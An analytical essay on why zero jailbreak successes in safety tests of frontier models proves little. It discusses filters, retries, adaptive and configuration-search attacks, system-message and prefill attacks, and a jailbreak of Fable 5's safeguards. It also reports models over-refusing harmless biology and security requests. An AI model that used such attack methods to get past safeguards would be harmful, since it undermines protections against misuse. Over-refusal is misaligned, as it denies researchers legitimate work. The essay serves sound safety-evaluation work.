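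The prior matters even more for the main question, whether any universal jailbreak exists. Two people might both start out 50% sure that none of FAR.AI's possible variants works. The first thinks that, if some do work, their share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After 1,000 failures, this person is 99.9% sure that none works. The second thinks that, if some do work, their share could be anywhere from one in 100 million upwards, with each tenfold range equally likely. The same 1,000 failures raise this person's confidence to only 63%, because a space with very few working variants would usually produce zero successes as well.

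The second person's beliefs seem more realistic for a well-defended model. Developers find and fix the attacks that work often, so any that remain are likely to be rare.

Software engineers debated this question in the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered programs whose failure could be catastrophic. They recalled in 2011 that they did the work because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

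In their Bayesian version, if the tester starts with no strong beliefs, a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of getting through the next thousand. The same calculation applies to FAR.AI's variants. Under the uniform prior, after 1,000 variants have failed, there is about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 random variants will include at least one universal jailbreak. Claiming much more than this requires evidence from outside the test, such as an understanding of how the safeguards work and why they should hold.

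Engineers do use failure-free testing for more modest targets. The safety standard IEC 61508 has a table of how many failure-free demands a program needs to qualify for each level of reliability, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex containing it is informative and not binding. Such tables make sense when the test resembles normal use, but a model's safeguards, unlike factory software, face opponents who search for an input that makes them fail.

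### Retries and scale

A success rate close to zero can still be a problem if the attacker can try again. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Anthropic reports that this chance was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If the true rate were 0.2% per attempt, a tester who made 100 independent attempts would see no successes 82% of the time.

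Results for older models show how much the success rate can rise with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface for up to 200 attempts. The last column below shows what the success rate would be if each attempt succeeded independently at the one-attempt rate.

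| Model | One attempt | After retries | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

These rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row, retries helped the attacker less than they would have if attempts were independent, probably because of the clustering described above. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average success rate for one attempt is 5%. With enough retries, the attacker is almost certain to succeed in the first scenario but never succeeds in the second, so the average can't rise above 50%.

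Treating retries as independent overstates their average effect, so it is a safe way to extend the upper bound from a zero result to repeated attempts. If the success rate for one attempt is at most 0.30%, the rate within 15 attempts is at most 4.4%, and within 100 it is at most 26%. These bounds apply to the average, and an attacker's chance of success at a particular weak spot can rise much faster.

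Anthropic points out that real attackers seldom get hundreds of attempts at the same target, and that each attempt raises the risk of detection. This is a fair point for a hosted product that bans accounts, but not for a model whose weights are public, since an attacker can retry indefinitely on a private computer.

Many attackers who each make a few attempts can have the same effect as one persistent attacker. A bound of 0.30% allows for up to 3,000 successes on a service that receives a million malicious requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need three million independent attempts without a success. At the roughly nine cents per prompt that FAR.AI paid for Grok, those attempts would cost about $270,000 for one model, and the test would fail if even one attempt succeeded.

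Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the probability that each query will produce harmful behaviour, rather than just counting whether it did. This probability can be tiny but still measurable, even for a query that produced nothing harmful when tested. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

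With this method, two models that both score zero could get very different forecasts, because one may have come close to failing many times and the other never. An outside tester who sees only finished answers would have to estimate the probabilities of failure by repeating queries a great many times, so the method would save much less work. The forecast also depends on later queries resembling the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to send different ones.

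## What besides robustness can produce a zero?

A larger sample tightens the bound on how often attacks succeed, but it can't show why the tested attacks failed. The judge may have missed some successes. Even with a perfect judge, a model can score zero because a filter blocks every request on a subject, the model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak, or its developer already knew the attacks. The tester's settings can also produce a zero.

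### A filter that blocks the whole subject

FAR.AI sent its 360 harmful requests to each model without a jailbreak, and Timm and colleagues recorded how often the provider's filters rejected them before the model wrote anything. In each cell below, the first figure is for the technical requests in DeepHarm and the second is for the cruder ones in Propensity.

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
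|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% / 83.3% | 97.2% / 100% | 80.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Chemical | 38.9% / 38.9% | 2.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Cyber | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 80.6% / 94.4% | 100% / 100% |
| Explosives | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 100% / 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% / 8.3% | 0% / 0% | 19.9% / 2.8% | 100% / 100% |

Fable 5's filters rejected every request in all ten combinations of dataset and domain, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rates ran from 0% to 100%.

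Blocking everything may be excellent protection. A terrorist who can't get a question through to the model can't get an answer from it. But it leaves the model itself untested, because an attack has to get past the filter and then get the model to comply:

chance of success = chance of passing the filter × chance that the model complies once the request has passed

If no attack in a test passes the filter, the tester will count zero successes whether the second factor is 0%, 100% or anything in between. This matters if somebody later finds a way past the filter, as Zhu and colleagues did on three other Claude models, or if the developer gives anyone the model without the filter. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as the safeguarded public version of Claude Mythos 5. FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5 is almost no evidence about how Mythos 5 would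 respond to the same attacks without those filters.

The rates in the table are for plain requests, but attackers disguise requests partly to get them past filters. FAR.AI has not published the equivalent rates for its 1,500 variants. The filters probably explain much of Fable 5's zero, but some variants may have got past them and been refused by the model.

Blanket blocking is a poor explanation for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes. Its filters let through at least 97% of the plain chemical requests, yet none of those requests got a harmful answer, and no variant became a universal jailbreak in chemistry. Something after the input filter must have prevented harmful answers, unless the filter blocks jailbreaks more often than plain requests.

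For Gemini and Grok, biology was the only domain where the filters stopped most plain requests and the only one where random search found no universal jailbreaks. Gemini's filters stopped nothing in three of the other four domains, so Google might greatly improve its score just by extending the biology filter to those three.

FAR.AI's check that the models recognised its requests as harmful doesn't help distinguish the model's behaviour from the filter's. Timm and colleagues counted a blocked attempt at classification as a "harmful" verdict, so Fable 5 could have scored perfectly without the model processing any of the requests.

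### What blocking costs other users

A filter that rejects every harmful request may be accurate, or it may be blocking whole subjects. Testers have to send harmless requests to find out which, and companies that measure models' general abilities did this with Fable 5 more or less by accident. One of them, Vals AI, ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

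Those two scores also imply that the filters refused between about 37.6% and 44.4% of the exam questions. The lower figure is the share that Opus 4.8 must have answered correctly on Fable 5's behalf, and the upper figure is the share that counted as failures. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which suggests that the filters respond much more to a question's subject than to whether it is harmful.

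Most customers would hardly notice the filters' refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The refusals almost entirely affect biologists, chemists and security engineers, some of whom work on defences against the attacks that the filters are meant to prevent.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, built a test that measures how often models refuse harmless biology requests as well as dangerous ones. It has 398 requests that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 52 models, tested without jailbreaks. The models that refused dangerous requests most reliably also refused harmless ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous requests, the highest rate of any model, and answered only 76.3% of the harmless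 ones, the lowest. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. The harmless requests that Sonnet 4.6 refused were mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones, such as general questions about biosafety or bioweapons, rather than on ordinary biology.

Later results suggest that some of this over-refusal added very little protection. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless requests on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, but refused about 99% of the dangerous ones both times. Anthropic had apparently been blocking about a fifth of the harmless requests with no visible safety benefit, although a test with jailbreaks might have shown one.

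A tester who wants to measure over-refusal has to choose harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because testing only ordinary questions can miss it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares several defences against jailbreaks. With two of them, a model refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

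Artificial Analysis includes this comparison in its Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026. Its harmful and harmless requests concern the same types of harm, and the combined score gives more weight to refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so there is little argument over what a model should refuse.

A combined score can hide a difference in security. Suppose refusing harmful requests gets two thirds of the weight and answering harmless ones gets the rest. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 57% of harmless ones scores 85. A model that refuses 90% and answers 98% scores 93, although harmful requests succeed ten times as often. Somebody choosing a model for a customer help desk might reasonably prefer the second one, but somebody worried about nerve agents would want to see the two rates separately.

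A model can refuse most dangerous requests without over-refusing harmless ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on SecureBio's test. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests and refused 64.6% of the dangerous ones. That was the second-highest refusal rate, but Beam still failed to refuse 35.4% of the dangerous requests.

Testers can detect blanket blocking fairly easily. Many APIs return a code when a filter stops a request, and Marshall and colleagues used these codes to tell filter blocks from refusals written by the model. A jailbreak tester could publish the same breakdown for the attack prompts, next to the answer rate on harmless requests from the same domain. If the filter stopped nearly everything in both groups, the filter produced the zero. The tester could then find out what the model would have done only if the developer allowed them to switch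 the filter off.

### Refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak

MLCommons found that three of the eight models it tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had negative resilience gaps, meaning that they were safer under jailbreak than without it. Maple and colleagues offer competing explanations, some of which fit better than others, but say that their data can't separate them.

A perfectly robust model would respond to the disguised request exactly as it responds to the plain version, so the gap between them would be zero. Robustness can't fully explain a gap below zero, because that requires the attack to add refusals.

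A model that has learned to recognize jailbreaks might refuse a borderline request inside a role-play but grant the same request when it is asked plainly. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train models to reject prompts with the characteristics of a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. The results for sexual content fit this explanation. Models gave unsafe answers to plain requests more often for sexual content than for any other harm, and it was the only harm for which the overall rate of unsafe answers fell under attack.

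The models may also have failed to understand the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues describe a threshold of ability below which a model can't decode the attack, so it responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety. Once a model is above that threshold, the attack works unless its safety training covers the disguised form. This may well explain why encoded requests worked poorly across the whole test. It is less convincing for these three models, because they were among the larger ones and the three smaller models understood the attacks well enough to do about 21 points worse.

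The judge could also produce a negative gap by missing harmful answers in odd formats, which attacks tend to produce. It might also raise more false alarms on the plain requests, because a long, careful answer about a crime is easier to mistake for a violation than a one-line refusal is. MLCommons' judge was prone to false alarms, so the second possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets.

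Finally, some of the gap may be due to chance. Each model's plain rate comes from 264 answers. If 11% of them are unsafe, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a gap of minus two or three points.

A tester could separate most of these explanations by putting *harmless* requests inside the same jailbreaks.

| Response to a harmless request inside a jailbreak | Likely reason for the low success rate |
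|---|---|
| Refusal | The model or a filter reacts to the look of the prompt |
| Nonsense, or an answer to some other question | The model didn't understand the prompt |
| A correct answer | Robustness, or a judge that misread the harmful answers |

Nikolić and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax using questions with known answers. These questions would suit this test because a computer can mark the responses. The test would cost little more than the original attack run.

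A model that refuses prompts because they look like known jailbreaks will stop people who use those familiar forms. It will also annoy novelists and programmers by refusing harmless prompts that contain characters or structured text, and it has no protection against attacks that look different. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness by rewriting harmful tasks from MLCommons' safety benchmark in styles borrowed from the humanities, keeping the harmful aim without the usual phrasing. A model that allows zero successes on a standard catalogue of attacks but fails on the rewritten tasks has learned to recognize the catalogue's style.

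### Attacks that the developer already knows

A developer that has a copy of the test can train its model on it. The model may then refuse every attack in the test while still being vulnerable to others that work the same way. 0DIN's falling counts for successive Claude models, for example, may partly reflect fixes to particular jailbreaks.

MLCommons therefore withholds the attacks' identities, the finished prompts and the code, though it publishes the categories, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It also withholds the models and instructions that make up its judge, because a developer could otherwise tune a model to score better with the judge without making its answers any safer. Maple and colleagues also warn that publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally.

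Secrecy makes the results harder to check. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark, requires researchers who submit attacks to publish them so that others can repeat the experiments. MLCommons instead stores its evidence for authorised auditors, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. MLCommons's approach seems the better compromise for a score that companies will quote in sales material. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately.

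MLCommons took its 264 plain requests from a public practice set, so a developer could have trained its model to refuse them, though not their disguised versions. Gray Swan keeps all its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data.

Testing a hosted model exposes the attacks to the developer, even if the tester never publishes them. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions under those terms. A jailbreak tester faces the same choice, and a set of attacks is only certain to be new to the developer the first time it is run.

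FAR.AI had the same problem, because its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 sent the attacks through Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers two weeks before it tested the newer models. In principle, the developers had time to study the attacks. This probably made little difference, because the older models had also scored zero. SpaceXAI's servers had also received the attacks in June, and Grok 4.5 still did worse than Grok 4.3 in random search. The risk will be greater in later editions, because FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication.

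Developers don't always fix attacks they could know about. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that FAR.AI sent it in plain form, but the public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. *Security Stress Test* reports a 100% success rate in every domain, with about 15 minutes of effort by an attacker. The attack used only the ordinary user prompt. MLCommons' attackers had the same access, so a difference in access can't explain why the model looked so good in MLCommons' test.

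Known attacks are still worth running because a success reveals a serious problem that the developer could have found with an online search. If none succeeds, the model may be robust or may have been recently patched against those attacks, and the tester needs attacks the developer hasn't seen to tell which. The best design would pair each public jailbreak with a new one that uses the same mechanism in different words. If the public ones fail and the new ones succeed, the developer has patched only the wording.

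### Settings, products and dates

Reasoning is the setting most likely to change the result. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning tends to help the defense because the model has more room to notice the trick and a monitor has more text to read. High settings make jailbreaks harder to find, so the hundreds that FAR.AI found on Grok and Gemini are more damning. But a zero at a high setting is weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker can choose the weakest setting that the API offers. Cisco's conversational attacks succeeded about twice as often on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off.

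FAR.AI screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since lower settings remain untested. Less reasoning may not always make a model more vulnerable, because *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) links thinking to an increased risk of jailbreaks. A tester can find out how the setting affects a particular model by running a sample of attacks at the lowest and highest settings.

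A limit on answer length can also produce false refusals, because the judge will count an attack as failed if the API cuts off the reply before the harmful part. FAR.AI allowed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 128,000 tokens (chunks of text, usually shorter than a word), but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 only 8,192. The lower limit is unlikely to explain the older models' zeros. Timm and colleagues saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and Gemini had the same lower limit when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for it.

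Sometimes testers receive no answer. Marshall and colleagues count an empty response as a refusal if they can't recover any reasoning from it either. That is reasonable when a safeguard blocked the answer, but a technical fault would look the same. Testers should report empty and truncated answers separately, and resend those prompts before counting them.

A prompt sent to one model may also be answered by another, depending on the product. When Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt to Fable 5 through the API, the user got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, the prompt went to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Someone testing Fable 5 there could spend half the test attacking Opus 4.8 and not know it without searching the logs.

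An API can also give attackers controls that a chat window doesn't. Two of the three attacks that FAR.AI used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed control over the system message, which sets a model's standing instructions, and one of those also needed to write the start of the model's reply. Each worked 99.6% of the time. A tester who only typed into a chat window couldn't have tried either, so a zero from a consumer app doesn't show that the API is robust.

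Even the same product changes from week to week. SecureBio repeated its biology test on several models, with these results:

| Model | Dates | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July 2 | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July 2 | 67.2% → 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July 2 | 80.2% → 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
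| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July 2 | 94.9% → 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | About 99% both times | 37.3% → 56.7% |

Gemini's refusals in May all came from the model itself. By July, nearly all of them were API-level blocks, so Google had apparently added a filter or made an existing one much stricter. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreaks in biology. If it had run the same attacks in May, it might have found some, and anyone comparing the two results would have concluded that the model had improved, rather than the filtering.

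Safeguards can weaken too. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on SecureBio's dangerous requests was 15 percentage points lower in July than in May, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the model in the same week as the July test. The two results are compatible because SecureBio's list includes research questions that verified scientists may legitimately ask, and OpenAI could have relaxed its policy on those without making weapons advice easier to get. No one outside OpenAI could have discovered this difference without running both tests.

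A tester should be able to avoid this problem with an open-weight model by keeping a copy of the exact model it tested. MLCommons instead ran its models through a hosting company, Together AI, and lost two of the ten it had selected when the company changed which models it offered.

For hosted models, the tester can send a fixed set of control requests, some harmful and some harmless, at the start and end of the test. If the refusal rates or the share of API-level blocks differ between the two runs, the safeguards changed during the test and the count combines results from two versions of the product. Repeating the control requests later would show whether the product had changed since the test, but the tester would have to rerun the attacks to learn whether they all still fail. SecureBio now reruns its requests regularly, and 0DIN reruns its stored jailbreaks every week.

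## Why are models that scored zero later broken?

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic gave two outside groups the launch version of the model's safeguards against hacking. One group, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 doesn't name, tried 30 public jailbreaks and got harmful answers to 0% of its requests. The other group, UK AISI, took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

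Both results can be right, because the two groups were doing different things. Running a fixed set of attacks estimates how often attacks of that kind work. Someone trying to break the model searches for an attack and can stop at the first one that works. A low success rate on the fixed set doesn't show that no working attack exists, or that one would be hard to find.

### Frequency and search

This argument is mostly right, but testing and searching are less separate than it implies. FAR.AI's random draw estimates a frequency, but the expert pool did much better on the two weaker models because it is partly a search. Contestants in a bug bounty search harder, because they see the model's replies and adapt. A result of zero successes is therefore stronger evidence of resistance when the testers have searched more.

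Many attackers will copy a jailbreak from a forum, try it a few times and give up rather than search for one that works. The success rate of a catalogue of public jailbreaks is close to the right measure of a model's resistance to these attackers.

The most important step is the last one, from "rare" to "hard to find". Suppose a bicycle lock has four dials and 10,000 combinations, one of which opens it. A tester who tries 1,000 different combinations at random has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A thief who guesses blindly will need about 5,000 tries on average, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief will need at most 40. Only one combination in 10,000 opens the lock in either case, so the tester can't tell from a result of zero whether the lock is good or clicks.

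Language models that resist standard attacks still seem vulnerable to attacks adapted to their defences. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered defence against which a standard attack succeeded 0% of the time and an adapted attack succeeded 71% of the time. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial models, using 7,826 harmful requests and a panel of three judge models. The two Claude models resisted most attacks and almost completely neutralised static disguises, and most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks. Franco (2026), who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has since extended the work to Fable 5.1.

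Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5 let several kinds of attacker loose on nearly the same safeguards.

| Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreaks on single requests | 0% of harmful requests answered |
| Public bounty contestants* | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty contestants | 2,000 submissions | None |
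| 10a Labs* | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AISI | A few hours | A jailbreak for single questions |
| UK AISI | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |

*These testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, at least for most of their work.

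At the public bounty's success rate of 0.002% per attempt, UK AISI would be expected to need tens of thousands of attempts, or hundreds of hours, to break the safeguards. It succeeded quickly, but the two results aren't entirely comparable, because UK AISI's quick success was only on single questions, while bounty contestants had to get the model to carry out whole hacking tasks. Anthropic also points out that the contestants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and that they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. They therefore had much less feedback to guide their search than a well-equipped attacker would have.

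Anthropic's automated attacker had that feedback, and it completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. So Fable 5's safeguards were much better than its predecessors' even against an attacker that could adapt, and a test that reported only zeros couldn't have measured that improvement.

### Every setting of the same attack

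A search doesn't have to be clever. Many published attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report the success rate for just one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two known attacks in many configurations on 100 harmful requests. They then counted the requests that at least one configuration had broken:

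union coverage = requests broken by at least one configuration / all requests

| Attack | Model | Best single configuration | All configurations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting (9 configurations) | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% |
| Iterative rewriting (9 configurations) | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding (36 configurations) | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding (36 configurations) | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% |
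| Encoding (36 configurations) | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% |

The best single configuration had a success rate 18 to 33 percentage points below that of all configurations combined. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 encoding configurations had a success rate of 0%, so a tester who picked one of those would have reported zero successes, even though every request succeeded under at least one other configuration.

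The three researchers conclude that the configurations complement each other, with different ones breaking different requests. Their data don't quite establish this, because more configurations also mean more tries. On Llama-3.1-8B the average success rate was 2.69%. If each configuration independently had that chance of breaking each request, 36 tries would break about 62% of the requests, more than the 43% they observed. Running the best configuration 36 times would show how much of the gain comes from retrying. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over 36 tries. The models are small and have no filters around them, so the size of the gap may be quite different on a commercial product.

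An attacker benefits whether the gain comes from variety or from luck, but the difference affects FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker has ten variants, each of which works on a different tenth of the requests in a domain. Together they get an answer to every request, but each falls far short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and most would fail its first screen. FAR.AI would record zero universal jailbreaks for the model.

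### How long experts need

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a rough metric, but unlike a success rate, it can separate weak safeguards from strong ones even when the experts always succeed in the end.

His ten-minute and seven-hour models show why a catalogue of known attacks stops being informative as safeguards improve. A public attack that the team already knew broke the first model, so a catalogue test would have caught the problem. To break the second, the experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A catalogue test might well have scored zero on that model, and the score would have been the same if the experts had needed seven hundred hours instead of seven.

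Both tests covered biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. A zero on biology is therefore weak evidence that a model resists other misuse. The time needed to break a model also varied by company, from 30 minutes to five hours across their latest models.

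A score of zero is also weak evidence about the developer's next model, unless the developer keeps working on safeguards. UK AISI found that models' scores on a general science test explained less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance in an attack competition (R² = 0.097). It attributes the improvement in resistance mainly to investment in defences.

The 2026 figures are less complete. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that in April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29. OpenAI may have fixed UK AISI's jailbreak in between, but FAR.AI's zero clearly can't mean that no competent team could have jailbroken the model that year.

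Defenses may have improved between 2025 and 2026 even though the attack time fell from seven hours to six, because the attackers are getting better too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improve. If both sides improve equally, the time stays the same. UK AISI also warns against comparing its times for Fable 5 with those for other models, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

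### Does a costlier search keep attackers out?

An imperfect safeguard can still be useful, just as a lock that takes an expert seven hours to pick will stop most burglars. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar jailbreak. It also argues that strong defences on the best models provide an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available to malicious users.

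Anthropic makes a similar argument for Fable 5. It expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, not to be perfectly robust. The launch tests give this some support. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers, needed five days to adapt a jailbreak from an earlier version of the safeguards, and used it to exploit one vulnerability in the Firefox browser. A real attacker would also have to avoid detection during those days.

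The weakness in this reply is that only one person has to do the search. If somebody spends a week finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everybody else can use it with almost no effort. The protection provided by the original difficulty then depends on how fast the developer notices and patches the hole. With a hosted model this might take hours or days, but nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model.

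Seven hours is also less than a long working day. It's a real obstacle for a disturbed teenager but a trivial one for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The deterrence argument is therefore strong for the many attackers with little skill or patience, but much weaker for the few who could do the most damage.

### Anthropic's classifiers since 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are input and output filters trained from written rules about what is allowed. In early 2025 the company reported that red-teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. It then invited the public to attack a demonstration of a later version for a week. Four participants got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

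McKenzie and colleagues think this kind of red-teaming may be a good guide to security against attackers of low or moderate sophistication. They warn that it could severely overestimate security against more sophisticated attackers because testing time is limited. The public challenge's results partly support this warning, but they could also differ because the system had changed and many more people were attacking it.

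By January 2026 Anthropic had a new generation of classifiers. CNAS quotes the company's figures of more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, which produced no universal jailbreak, although testers did find narrower ones. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the January result, because hours of failed attacks don't show whether a system can resist a new kind of attack. Nobody knows what the testers would have found if they had known about the technique.

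Fable 5's defences against hacking use the same general two-stage design. An activation probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Trajectory Labs tried UK AISI's new technique against these safeguards for about five days. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. So the defenders had caught up, at least against one team working for that long.

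### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

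On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1.

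Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. The argument is about how much that mattered.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as a narrow jailbreak that identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, and that if the whole industry had to withdraw models over findings like this, nearly all new releases would stop. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

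The government disagreed. Sources told Axios that Amazon had said the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. CNAS reports that the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access.

Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic, which supplied much of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement left out. The company reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and says she isn't being paid. She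 calls the behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence, in a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduces.

That explanation is incomplete, because Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* points out. Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's researchers got past the block only on requests within that margin, without obtaining anything dangerous. If so, the safeguard failed to block what it was built to block, but the failure gave an attacker almost nothing new.

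Anthropic trained another classifier anyway, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after this change, so its result of zero successes applies to the model with the new classifier. FAR.AI probably wouldn't have counted Amazon's jailbreak even without the change, because a technique that unlocks one kind of task can't work on 75% of the requests about hacking.

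Other claims about Fable 5 were circulating that month, and a count of successes isn't enough to assess them. 0DIN had its eleven known jailbreaks. Another researcher published what appeared to be harmful answers. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of them hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

### What "no universal jailbreak" leaves out

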